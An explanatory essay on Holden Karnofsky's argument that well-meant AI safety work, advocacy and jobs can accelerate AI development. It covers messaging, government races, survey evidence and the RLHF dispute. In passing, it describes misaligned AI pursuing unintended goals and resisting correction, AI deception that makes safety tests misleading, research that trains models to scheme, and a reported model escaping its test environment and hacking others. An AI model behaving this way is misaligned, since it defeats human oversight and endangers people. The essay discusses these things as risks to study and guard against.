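# Holden Karnofsky's warning that well-meant actions can speed up AI development

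## Why does Karnofsky think well-meant actions can make AI more dangerous?

People who try to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer can end up making it more dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who now works at the AI company Anthropic, has given this warning in one form or another since 2021. He worries that by helping to build AI or spreading excitement about its power, these people bring very powerful systems into the world before anyone knows how to control them.

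Karnofsky came to AI risk from charity evaluation. He co-founded GiveWell, whose recommendations direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to charities, and then Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has been one of the largest funders of work on AI risk since 2015, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI* that he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. There he works on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published policy on the safeguards it should have as its models become more capable. GovAI reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that he led the February 2026 revision, which Anthropic justified partly by arguing against slowing down on its own.

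Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and one of its founders. Her brother Dario, once Karnofsky's roommate, is its chief executive. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, Karnofsky said that he was not a neutral party and that people should judge his arguments instead of trusting him. The host, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky has also disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI through his wife. His 2021 warning against speeding up AI, or against backing a favourite company, did not obviously benefit Anthropic, but his later argument that a careful company should not generally stop alone does, so it deserves closer scrutiny.

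### The "most important century"

The warning grew out of a set of posts on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, in which he argued that this could be the most important century in human history. *The "most important century" blog post series* summarizes his argument, which starts from economics. For most of history, more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This feedback loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when extra wealth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could come up with ideas would restore the loop, because extra resources could then pay for more researchers in the form of software.

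In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky calls this kind of AI PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement." PASTA would be a system, or a collection of systems, that can automate essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology, though it need not be good at everything people do. It would be one form of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world at least as radically as the industrial revolution did.

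The danger comes from how developers train such systems. They use trial and error, strengthening whatever internal connections lead to a good score, and can mostly only guess why the resulting system works. It may therefore pick up aims they did not intend, which is what Karnofsky means by misaligned AI. In one of his examples, a system scores well whenever it gains control of more electric power, because advancing technology often has that result. It starts to pursue electric power directly, and nobody notices the difference until the system is quite powerful. Such a flaw would matter little in a chess program, but PASTA could copy itself, improve its own design, and perhaps outwit or outnumber the people trying to correct it.

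In *Call to Vigilance*, the last post of the series, Karnofsky estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Some forecasts have since become much shorter. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. This is narrower than PASTA, which also covers the rest of science, but it is the part that would contribute most directly to building better AI.

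### Two frames that pull apart

In the September 2021 Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky explains that it is hard to know how to respond to such high stakes because sensible people looking at the same situation recommend opposite things. He sorts their views into two frames. In the caution frame, the main danger is building powerful AI too fast or carelessly, so that everyone loses. In the competition frame, the most important question is which country, company or people build it first.

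Karnofsky bases the caution frame on a ranking of possible futures. He ranks misaligned AI as the worst. The next worst is a world in which rival powers already have the advanced technology and race to expand, or fight, before the others can lock in control. A negotiated settlement between countries would be better, and the best outcome would be enough coordination to put off every irreversible step while people worked out what future they wanted. He does not treat this order as fixed, because a rivalry won by people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI.

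Someone who takes the caution frame might oppose hawkish foreign policy and build trust between the major powers, perhaps through meetings like the Pugwash conferences, which aim to reduce the risk of military conflict. They might also discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI, and urge laboratories to consider the consequences of their research before publishing it or scaling it up. Someone who takes the competition frame might press for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up the laboratories whose leaders seem likely to make wise decisions.

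A campaign to get a democratic government to spend more on AI research could help if the main question is whether a democracy or a dictatorship develops advanced AI first. But if the main danger is haste, the campaign leaves less time for safety research and gives the rival a reason to hurry too. The campaigner's motives are the same in both cases, so examining them can't settle which case is real.

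The two frames don't always imply a particular speed of AI development. Karnofsky points out that a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it gains a large enough lead to take more care later. He also says he puts "serious weight on both frames" and is unsure which matters more, or whether either is much help.

Karnofsky expects people to lean too far towards competition. Helping good guys beat bad guys stirs people more than preventing an impersonal disaster caused by sloppy design or a general rush, and people tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured company or country is also lucrative and exciting, while urging restraint seldom is. Falling behind a frightening rival is easy to picture, whereas misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. These are reasons to suspect that the competition frame would be popular even if it were wrong,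 and so to treat its popularity as weaker evidence for it, but they don't show that it is wrong.

Karnofsky thinks the most helpful thing to know in settling the matter is how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to build AI systems that do not pursue aims of their own. If it is very hard, rushing risks the worst outcome on the list. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it as they wish, so it matters a great deal who that is. The Cold Takes post cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents saw less than a 5% chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future, others saw more than 95%, and the rest fell in between. Because the survey was informal and went to people who had already chosen to work on the problem, it cannot establish who is right, but it is good evidence that the specialists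 disagreed in 2021.

### From good intentions to more danger

Karnofsky did not lay out his warning as a formal argument. Pieced together from the 2021 posts, it runs roughly like this:

1. Making powerful AI safe takes time, both for technical research and for building trust between the parties who might otherwise race.
2. Some actions shorten that time by drawing money, talent or attention into AI development.
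3. Many of these actions are also exciting or lucrative, or feel like helping the right side, so the people taking them may not notice the cost.
4. People who sincerely want AI to go well may therefore make it more dangerous.

The argument's premises are empirical claims, and some have better support than others. The need for more time depends on how hard alignment is, which is unsettled, and on which years are in question. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky recalled that alignment research around 2016 was almost all conceptual, because no AI system was capable enough to be worth studying. Researchers can now train a model to scheme and then test ways of stopping it. Some safety work therefore had to wait for more capable AI, and an extra year in 2016 would probably have improved safety less than an extra year would today. The harm from acceleration thus probably depends on when it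 happens. This doesn't justify acceleration in general, because going faster also shortens the period in which people have capable systems to study and can still correct them.

It is hard to doubt that some actions bring powerful AI sooner, but Karnofsky doesn't estimate how much sooner in his 2021 posts. If a competitor would have done the same thing three months later, the action speeds up AI by at most about three months. His claim that people overlook this harm is a prediction about psychology, and he supports it with plausible reasons but no data.

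Karnofsky's argument also involves a value judgement. An action can leave less time for safety work while also putting a better government or company in the lead. Whether it makes the world more dangerous then depends on how bad one thinks each failure would be, so Karnofsky's conclusion depends heavily on how he ranks possible futures.

### A call to vigilance

Karnofsky ended his series with a "call to vigilance" rather than the call to action that usually closes writing about a neglected problem. He wanted the readers he had convinced to take whatever robustly helpful actions they could, and otherwise get into a position to act well later, rather than rush to do something and then move on. This meant learning about AI and the relevant parts of policy and national security, steering their careers towards these fields, and getting to know others with the same concerns. He also asked readers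 to fill in a form so that he and his colleagues could find them when their skills were needed.

A robustly helpful action is one likely to do good whichever frame proves more important. The Cold Takes post on the frames names four kinds:

- Technical research on alignment, such as training systems on human feedback or working out how they reason.
- Research on the open strategic questions, for example how soon transformative AI will come and whether governments or private companies should lead its development.
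- Helping governments and societies become, in his word, "nicer", meaning more inclusive in their values and more thoughtful in their decisions. A better-governed country is a good thing whether or not it wins a race.
- Spreading ideas and building communities, so that more people, especially in AI companies and governments, take misalignment seriously and care about the outcome for the whole world.

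Karnofsky also suggested donating, but with little enthusiasm. He thought that too few people understood the problem and that even a trillion dollars would not fix that.

This advice offers little guidance for what may be the most important century in history, and waiting can also do harm. If cautious people hold back until they have strategic clarity, they leave the field to people who never had doubts, and the important decisions may already have been made by the time that clarity comes. The problem is worse if advanced AI is forecast to arrive sooner. It is also unclear whether any action passes the test of robustness. If none does, the advice comes close to telling people to do nothing.

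In the 2021 posts, Karnofsky describes vigilance as involving a good deal of work, and he asks only that an action *seem* clearly valuable under both frames, not that its value be guaranteed. His view of the downsides of waiting has since changed a lot. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that he had called for vigilance because he had no actions to offer. By 2025 he saw plenty of concrete projects with measurable results, and thought it "insane" for listeners who care about the problem not to at least look for a job in the field.

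Karnofsky has conceded some ground on robustness, though. He said in the same interview that even alignment research could backfire by giving people a false sense of security, drawing effort away from a better approach, or helping a malicious group control its AI well enough to seize power. He puts the chance that a typical project does more good than harm in the very long run at barely above 50%. When Wiblin suggested 60% for effects over the next few decades, Karnofsky was broadly willing to agree.

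Wiblin objected that doubling all the safety work in the world would surely have better odds than that. Karnofsky agreed, because noise falls as the sample grows. For example, suppose each project independently has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm. The chance that helpful projects outnumber harmful ones is only about 54% with a hundred projects, but about 98% with ten thousand.

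Errors cancel out across many people only when they are independent, and the error Karnofsky warned about in 2021 is not. If excitement and money pull most well-meaning people towards speeding up AI, adding more of them adds to the mistake. The actions on his own list carry this risk, especially spreading ideas. Telling people that AI could transform the world may draw them into safety research, but it may just as easily draw them into the race to build AI. By early 2023 Karnofsky was advising readers on which messages about AI to spread, which to avoid, and which jobs to consider carefully before taking.

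## Can talking about AI's power and dangers speed up its development?

Karnofsky thinks it can, and he illustrates how with a story in the January 2023 Cold Takes post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. Someone who wants a friend to care about AI risk plans to explain first that AI could become enormously powerful within our lifetimes, and then that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. They start with AI's power because people rarely worry about a technology they think is unimportant. The friend soon accepts the first point, but the second is harder to understand. Before grasping it, the friend decides that people or countries they like must build powerful AI first, and starts helping them do it.

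As the friend believes, AI may well be powerful, and it may matter who builds it first. But the friend has missed that the builders may be unable to control what they build, in which case winning the race won't protect them. Hearing about AI's power without hearing about this risk is a bit like hearing about a new weapon, and the obvious response is to get it before the enemy does.

Warning people that AI is dangerous can still encourage them to develop it, just as countries develop weapons. Karnofsky points out that "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important." A listener who hears only that AI threatens the world has to guess how, and the easiest guess is that a hostile country will use it. People with the wrong danger in mind may also stop worrying too soon, for example once chatbots no longer give offensive answers.

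Karnofsky says he has seen something like this happen in "multiple significant instances", but he declines to name them, so readers can't check his main evidence.

### Messages that might avoid the problem

Karnofsky still wants people to explain the risks, but in enough detail that the listener could defend a reasonable position in a long argument, which is much harder than getting someone to nod along. The Cold Takes post recommends six ideas. He explains how the first two counter the friend's reaction, and it's fairly easy to infer from his descriptions how the other four would.

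| Message | How it might stop the friend from rushing off |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI could come into conflict with all humans | The danger reaches the people who build the AI, so getting there first doesn't make them safe |
| AI systems could behave deceptively, so evidence of safety can mislead | A few reassuring tests are no longer a good reason to go full speed ahead |
| AI projects should demonstrate safety before deploying powerful systems | Good intentions and a lead over rivals don't entitle a builder to go ahead |
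| Alignment research is valuable and admirable | Someone who now thinks AI is important has something to do besides building it |
| Companies and governments may need to act in unusual ways | The friend stops assuming that whatever makes a company succeed is good for humanity |
| The world isn't ready for this | Importance becomes a reason for care rather than excitement |

Karnofsky had already spent a year and a half telling readers that AI could be a huge deal, and soon. He admits in a footnote that this made him nervous, but he did it because people can hardly do useful work on a problem they have never taken seriously. He took some precautions. He named the series after a century because he expected that time frame to be less exciting to the people he worried about than to those he wanted to attract. He raised misaligned AI in two pieces before discussing how soon transformative AI might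 come. He accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them, because he thought people who came looking would pay closer attention. He doesn't claim to have got all the trade-offs right, and he offers no figures on what his readers went on to do.

Karnofsky rejects the view that efforts to raise awareness have done more harm than good by drawing investment into AI. Without those efforts, he thinks, there would be almost no awareness of the major risks and no community working on them. That world might have more time before dangerous AI arrives, but he thinks it would be worse on balance. This is a judgement more than a finding, since nobody can observe that world. It is easier to accept if, as he later said, alignment researchers could do little in the early years anyway.

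### Fewer demos and breakthrough papers

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Karnofsky published advice for AI companies in the Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*. He wrote that, by default, "the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better." Publicity attracts money, and he feared that too much money too fast would produce many incautious companies racing each other while alignment research, security and safety standards were still in their early stages.

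Karnofsky grants that companies need some publicity to recruit staff and raise funds, so he treats avoiding it as a default rather than a strict rule. Companies often restrict access to their models to stop people from making pornography or misleading images. For the risks he cares about most, he thinks the hype from seeing what a system can do could be more dangerous than those direct harms. He is also wary of releasing models openly, partly because of this hype.

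Karnofsky thought there was still time to avoid hype, because media attention fades quickly, there were many things AI still couldn't do, and investment had plenty of room to grow. He was right about investment. American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. But growth on that scale also makes it hard to believe that one company could have changed much by withholding its demos while its rivals showed theirs.

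Others told him that hype is useful because it helps society see what is coming. He replied that it gives a skewed picture, because people conclude from it that AI is powerful and scary and that people like them should build it. He didn't expect AI misbehaviour to correct this picture, because developers would probably find fixes that only seemed to work. He also expected that once AI was powerful enough, change would come too fast for society to adapt as it happened.

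This second reply is less convincing than the first. People can't ask for safeguards against a technology they have barely heard of, and they may learn something from a demonstration that they wouldn't learn from an essay. Karnofsky calls the case against hype and acceleration his "best guess" and says it isn't clear-cut.

### Why governments worried him most

Karnofsky was especially nervous about people in and around governments, above all in national security. He sees government culture as obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and not very interested in threats to the whole world, such as pandemics. An official who hears that AI is dangerous may conclude that their own country should build it first.

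The Cold Takes post *How major governments can help with the most important century* adds more reasons. Governments are "stickier" than companies, meaning they find it harder to get rid of rules and projects that no longer make sense. Even a very influential person has more trouble predicting what a government will do with their advice than what a company will. Lobbying a government also pushes AI up the list of things it might act on, whereas an AI company already works on AI.

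Karnofsky therefore makes only modest suggestions for governments. He thinks they should avoid premature action, including more research on making AI capable. He wants them to hire people who take both caution and competition seriously, and to fund alignment research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation. He also suggests gathering intelligence on other countries' progress. A government needs to know if a rival is close to deploying dangerous AI, and can avoid what he calls "premature and paranoid racing" if it learns that the rival isn't.

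Karnofsky (2023) also put the post about companies on the forum LessWrong, where a reader, Sam Ward, objected to the idea that companies shouldn't encourage governments to pay attention. Ward argued that governments have at least some incentive to consider the public good, while companies have a long record of ignoring the damage they do to others, from the East India Company in Bengal to tobacco and fossil fuels. He thought good internal governance at a few companies wouldn't spread to the rest. Karnofsky answered that there was truth in this, but the downsides of premature government involvement were also big. A third commenter thought government work was very important but hopeless.

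Ward's argument about incentives within a country is the more convincing one. A government that lets its own citizens come to harm may lose power, while a company may lose nothing. The argument applies less clearly to a race between countries, which is the situation Karnofsky had in mind, because a government has much weaker reasons to care about the risks it imposes on foreigners. But misaligned AI would also harm the government's own citizens, so an official who properly understood the danger would have a selfish reason to be cautious.

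### Did earlier warnings start a race?

Karnofsky's examples are secret, but there are public ones. The best known concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that misaligned AI could destroy humanity. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai" (tweet reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

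Altman was answering a critic, and "more than anyone else" is hard to take literally. But he helped found OpenAI, so he is well placed to say why it began. His account is also consistent with an email he sent to Elon Musk in May 2015, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

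OpenAI's founders seem a lot like the friend in the story, who runs off because he hasn't understood why haste is dangerous. But they had heard the argument against haste and started a company anyway, because they thought somebody would build AI regardless. Dario Amodei is a similar case. He left OpenAI to found Anthropic with colleagues who, Transformer reports, were alarmed by OpenAI's pace, but in 2024 he backed a strategy in which allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips.

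If people can understand the danger and still race to build AI, better explanations will not be enough. The first message to the friend in Karnofsky's table is that a careless winner loses too. It doesn't address the concern of someone who thinks they are the careful one and a careless rival is close to catching up.

There is fairly good evidence that warnings helped create a leading AI company, but no one knows how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. DeepMind already existed when Altman wrote to Musk, and without OpenAI, other companies might have done much of the same work somewhat later, either more or less carefully.

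People worried about AI risk may also have helped draw the US government into the AI race. Transformer traces President Biden's 2022 limits on chip exports to China partly to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. It also lists organizations that seem to have influenced the administration's thinking, including the think tank RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both received money from Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed and is also Transformer's main funder. After ChatGPT, key officials grew more worried about AGI and came to believe that the first country to reach it would gain lasting dominance.

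That is close to what Karnofsky feared, but the idea of a race with China also had other sources. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when Facebook faced regulation. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, which one official later dismissed as a sales pitch. Companies that wanted contracts or fewer rules had enough reason to talk about China even without warnings from worried researchers. And the export limits were meant to slow China down, so their effect on the overall pace of AI isn't obvious.

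### What experiments have measured

Fear of AI could also slow its development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that as the perceived harm from losing control of AI rises, self-interested countries have more room to agree on a moratorium. To choose between this and Karnofsky's account, researchers could show a message about AI's power or dangers to a random subset of participants, then ask all participants whether their own side should build AI faster. Nobody seems to have run exactly this experiment.

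The closest evidence is several years old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they told everyone that an AI arms race with China was beginning, and some people then read a short news article. One version urged the US to invest heavily and stay ahead. Another quoted Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third gave much the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all. Only the Musk version had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the US should invest more in military AI, by 27% according to GovAI.

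So a warning made people less keen to race. But the warning was about the race itself, which makes it closer to the messages Karnofsky recommends than to a bare statement that AI is dangerous. The article about staying ahead had little effect, which fits his warning less well. Perhaps it added nothing because everyone had just read that a race was under way. The failure of the Hawking version is also a reason not to rely too much on the success of the Musk one.

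Recent experiments provide strong evidence that warnings change what people believe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the US. Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers measured 19 outcomes, but did not measure support for racing to develop AI.

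Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied an event closer to the patient explanation Karnofsky wants. They surveyed 89 people before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session at Harvard. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the survey again didn't cover racing.

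Some evidence suggests that fear of AI and support for an arms build-up can go together. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the US. Each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale went with about 0.10 points more support for military use of AI, although the researchers had expected less support. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is powerful, and expect other countries to use it, want their own military to have it too. But people who see AI as risky may just see it as important, and a one-time survey can't separate the two explanations. The association is also small compared with the 0.45 points for perceived benefits.

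Rivals' actions seem to matter more. In a 2025 Gallup poll covered in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if other countries developed them first. But Gallup told respondents about a competitor, not about any danger from AI itself.

The evidence about hype in the ordinary sense is a little more direct. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI and the environment on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing the use of AI. The study covers only one narrow topic, but its results are in the direction Karnofsky would predict.

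Another problem is that, in practice, many people don't respond to his preferred messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages and say which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The study tested slogans, which Karnofsky never promised would work. Even so, a campaigner may have to choose between a message that mobilizes many people and one that few people will listen to in full.

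The choice may be getting easier. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story won support for safeguards in every focus group, both conservative and liberal. The story starts with current problems like jobs and harm to children, moves on to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then comes to future catastrophes. Campaigners can now point to a real AI that deceived people, which Karnofsky had to ask readers to imagine in 2023.

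### Washington since 2023

Karnofsky's fear about governments fits the White House in 2025 well. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan opens with the claim that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI, as RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes. The plan calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of AI infrastructure and more government purchases of AI, according to Transformer. These policies are nearly the opposite of Karnofsky's advice to avoid premature action.

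His explanation fits less well. Several of Trump's officials don't believe AGI is close, and one, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea harmful. For them, winning means getting the world to use American chips and software, a goal that doesn't depend on fear of superhuman AI.

The advice to find out what rivals are really doing looks better with time. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the research behind that article, as saying that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The story has some basis, since some heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. But even a mistaken belief that the other side is racing can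 lead to a real race. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, one Chinese participant said that the Action Plan had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

American voters are less single-minded than their government about leading in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. But in a poll of 2,702 voters reported in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most preferred stricter rules to keeping the lead over China. Many people evidently want both but would give up some of the lead if they had to choose.

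Congress has begun to move in that direction too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to Karnofsky's message that developers should show their systems are safe first. The draft SAFE AI Act would even let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These bills suggest that warnings about AI can lead politicians to regulate it, not only to want to build it faster. None of them is law yet, and the SAFE AI Act has a single Republican backer.

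## Which jobs and research projects might do more harm than good?

Karnofsky thinks people are far better at their jobs than at anything else they do, so their jobs are where they can do the most good and also a lot of harm. In his February 2023 Cold Takes post *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, he listed the work he wished more people were doing and warned that almost any of it would seem useless or harmful to someone.

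In the post, Karnofsky is much warier of some jobs than others, though he doesn't score them by how much they speed up AI. He readily recommends safety research and information security. He fears that someone will steal a careful developer's AI and deploy it recklessly, and he thought one more good security worker might help as much as one more alignment researcher. He also suggests advising governments, forecasting and working on political campaigns. But he calls taking a job at an AI company "debatable/tricky" if the job isn't specifically about safety or security.

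People in these jobs may help a company build dangerous AI before the world has paid much attention to the risks or prepared for them. Karnofsky links to Katja Grace, an AI researcher who argues this, and calls her view "a pretty reasonable take". If Grace is right, the better someone is at such a job, the more harm they do.

Karnofsky also tells readers not to assume that their work helps just because it counts as "safety research". He says most alignment researchers consider a lot of other people's work useless at best. Some think safe AI needs a radical conceptual breakthrough, and see jobs on his list as harmful if they leave less time to find one. He advises people to form their own view of the main risks, or to work for an organization whose leaders they trust. He also suggests that researchers take a day every few months to think about how their work could help and how it could fail.

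Karnofsky favours studying deception by deliberately training an AI to deceive people, even though such an AI could be dangerous. He accepts this risk because he would rather see AI systems try to deceive people while they still often fail than have a very powerful one learn to do it by accident.

His last piece of advice is to "jog, don't sprint", meaning to find a good job and work about as hard as at any other. He has seen people decide that the stakes are so high they must work around the clock, and he thinks this harms their judgement as well as their health. It probably also makes mistakes harder to correct, because someone who has given up everything for a project will find it hard to admit that the project is making AI more dangerous.

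### The bet on "Company X"

Karnofsky doesn't tell readers to avoid the debatable jobs. He sketches an argument that someone could make for working at a "Company X":

1. Company X is likely to deploy powerful AI more carefully and helpfully than others would.
2. It is likely to use that AI to reduce risks, for example by automating alignment research, and to make other decisions wisely too.
3. It is therefore worth accepting that Company X speeds up AI, in the hope that it makes things go better.

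He adds that this depends on how one views Company X compared to others. But the company has to be so much more careful than its rivals that it makes up for the time it takes away from everyone, and it has to stay that way under commercial pressure. Karnofsky admits that a company may struggle to be both careful and successful, since most of what he wants from it isn't what a company would do just to keep its lead.

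Employees may also be poor judges of their own company, as Karnofsky's warning about overconfidence suggests. Staff at several companies may each believe they work for Company X, and they can't all be right.

Open Philanthropy made a similar bet when it gave OpenAI $30 million, a grant that came with a board seat for Karnofsky. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it in the podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky said that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, but that it isn't the only consideration. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called OpenAI's overall effect "highly debatable" and said the grant was a separate question, because much of its purpose was to gain a say in OpenAI's early decisions.

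Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board had some value, but how much depends on what he changed by holding it, and he gave Patel no examples. He had left the board by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin said that OpenAI had lived up to perhaps 40% of its early promises, and that he felt somewhat duped.

Karnofsky wouldn't discuss OpenAI's record in that interview, but he advised judging an AI company by looking at everything it has done, comparing it with its competitors, and making a bet. He advised against trusting a company because of a single pledge or a clever governance structure. People who can't judge a company this way can still work on AI safety without trusting any AI company. Judging a company by its record is more sensible than relying on a promise, but the record only covers the past, and the company may behave differently once much more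 money is at stake.

### When safety research makes AI more useful

Safety research can also speed up AI development by making AI systems more capable, a side effect called a capabilities externality. The best-known dispute over this side effect concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and developers then train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards aligning more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

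Christiano defended his work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems before trying the basic solutions, and that building RLHF lets them see where it fails. RLHF also shares many parts with more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge them.

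He doubted that RLHF had sped up AI much. He wrote that other techniques worked nearly as well, and that companies would increasingly have adopted RLHF anyway. Without it, he thought, people might have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up. In a footnote he added later, he made a wild guess that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top 10. He thought that work had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

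Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the older model behind it. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was easy to talk to and because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

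The two disagreed less than it first seemed. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka said he was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023, an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. He guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT at all. Habryka still thought the effect was larger, because more of this money would go directly into building AGI and because there was some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race drastically.

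These are guesses by two well-informed people who had no way to measure the effect. A later commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained with the next-best alternative to RLHF and behaved much worse than ChatGPT. That would suggest RLHF mattered a lot commercially, but the claim about Microsoft's method was also a guess.

### What if someone else would have done it?

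Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have made no difference either way. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering.

A simple calculation, which is only an illustration and not one Karnofsky uses, shows the strengths and limits of the "someone else would have done it" defence. Suppose a project adds *b* days' worth of safety progress, where a day's worth is what all safety researchers together normally achieve in a day. The project also brings dangerous AI forward by *a* days, which removes *a* days of normal safety progress, so it helps only if *b* is greater than *a*. If *b* = 10 and *a* = 15, the world loses five days' worth of safety progress overall.

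If other people would have done part of the work anyway, only the rest counts. Let *q* be the share of the safety progress that others would have made anyway, and *p* the share of the acceleration they would have caused anyway. The net effect is then (1 − *q*)*b* − (1 − *p*)*a*.

| What others would have supplied anyway | Safety progress added | Time lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 days | 15 days | −5 days |
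| 80% of both | 2 days | 3 days | −1 day |
| 40% of the safety progress, 80% of the acceleration | 6 days | 3 days | +3 days |
| 80% of the safety progress, 40% of the acceleration | 2 days | 9 days | −7 days |

If others would have supplied the same share of a project's speedup and its safety benefit, the project does less harm but is still harmful. The defence works only if they would have copied the part that speeds up AI much more readily than the part that makes it safer. That is plausible for RLHF, because any company wants its chatbot to be helpful, whether or not it cares about the alignment research that could follow. But Christiano doesn't estimate the benefit in days, so even if RLHF sped up AI by the few days he estimates, we can't conclude that it did more good than harm.

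The calculation also treats every day as equally valuable. Christiano thinks that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because so few people were working to reduce the risk. He is right if RLHF made everything after it happen a week sooner, including the growth of safety research. But if safety research would have grown at the same pace anyway, the week is lost from the end of the time available, when more researchers have better models to study, and the loss is much greater.

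### A survey on whether to measure AI

Even research that only tests what AI can do can speed up its development, by showing investors what is worth funding and developers what to fix. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund better tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and wider research on what language models can do. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought it was worth doing because the results could convince people that AI was advancing fast, and because companies and governments could tie precautions to what the tests found.

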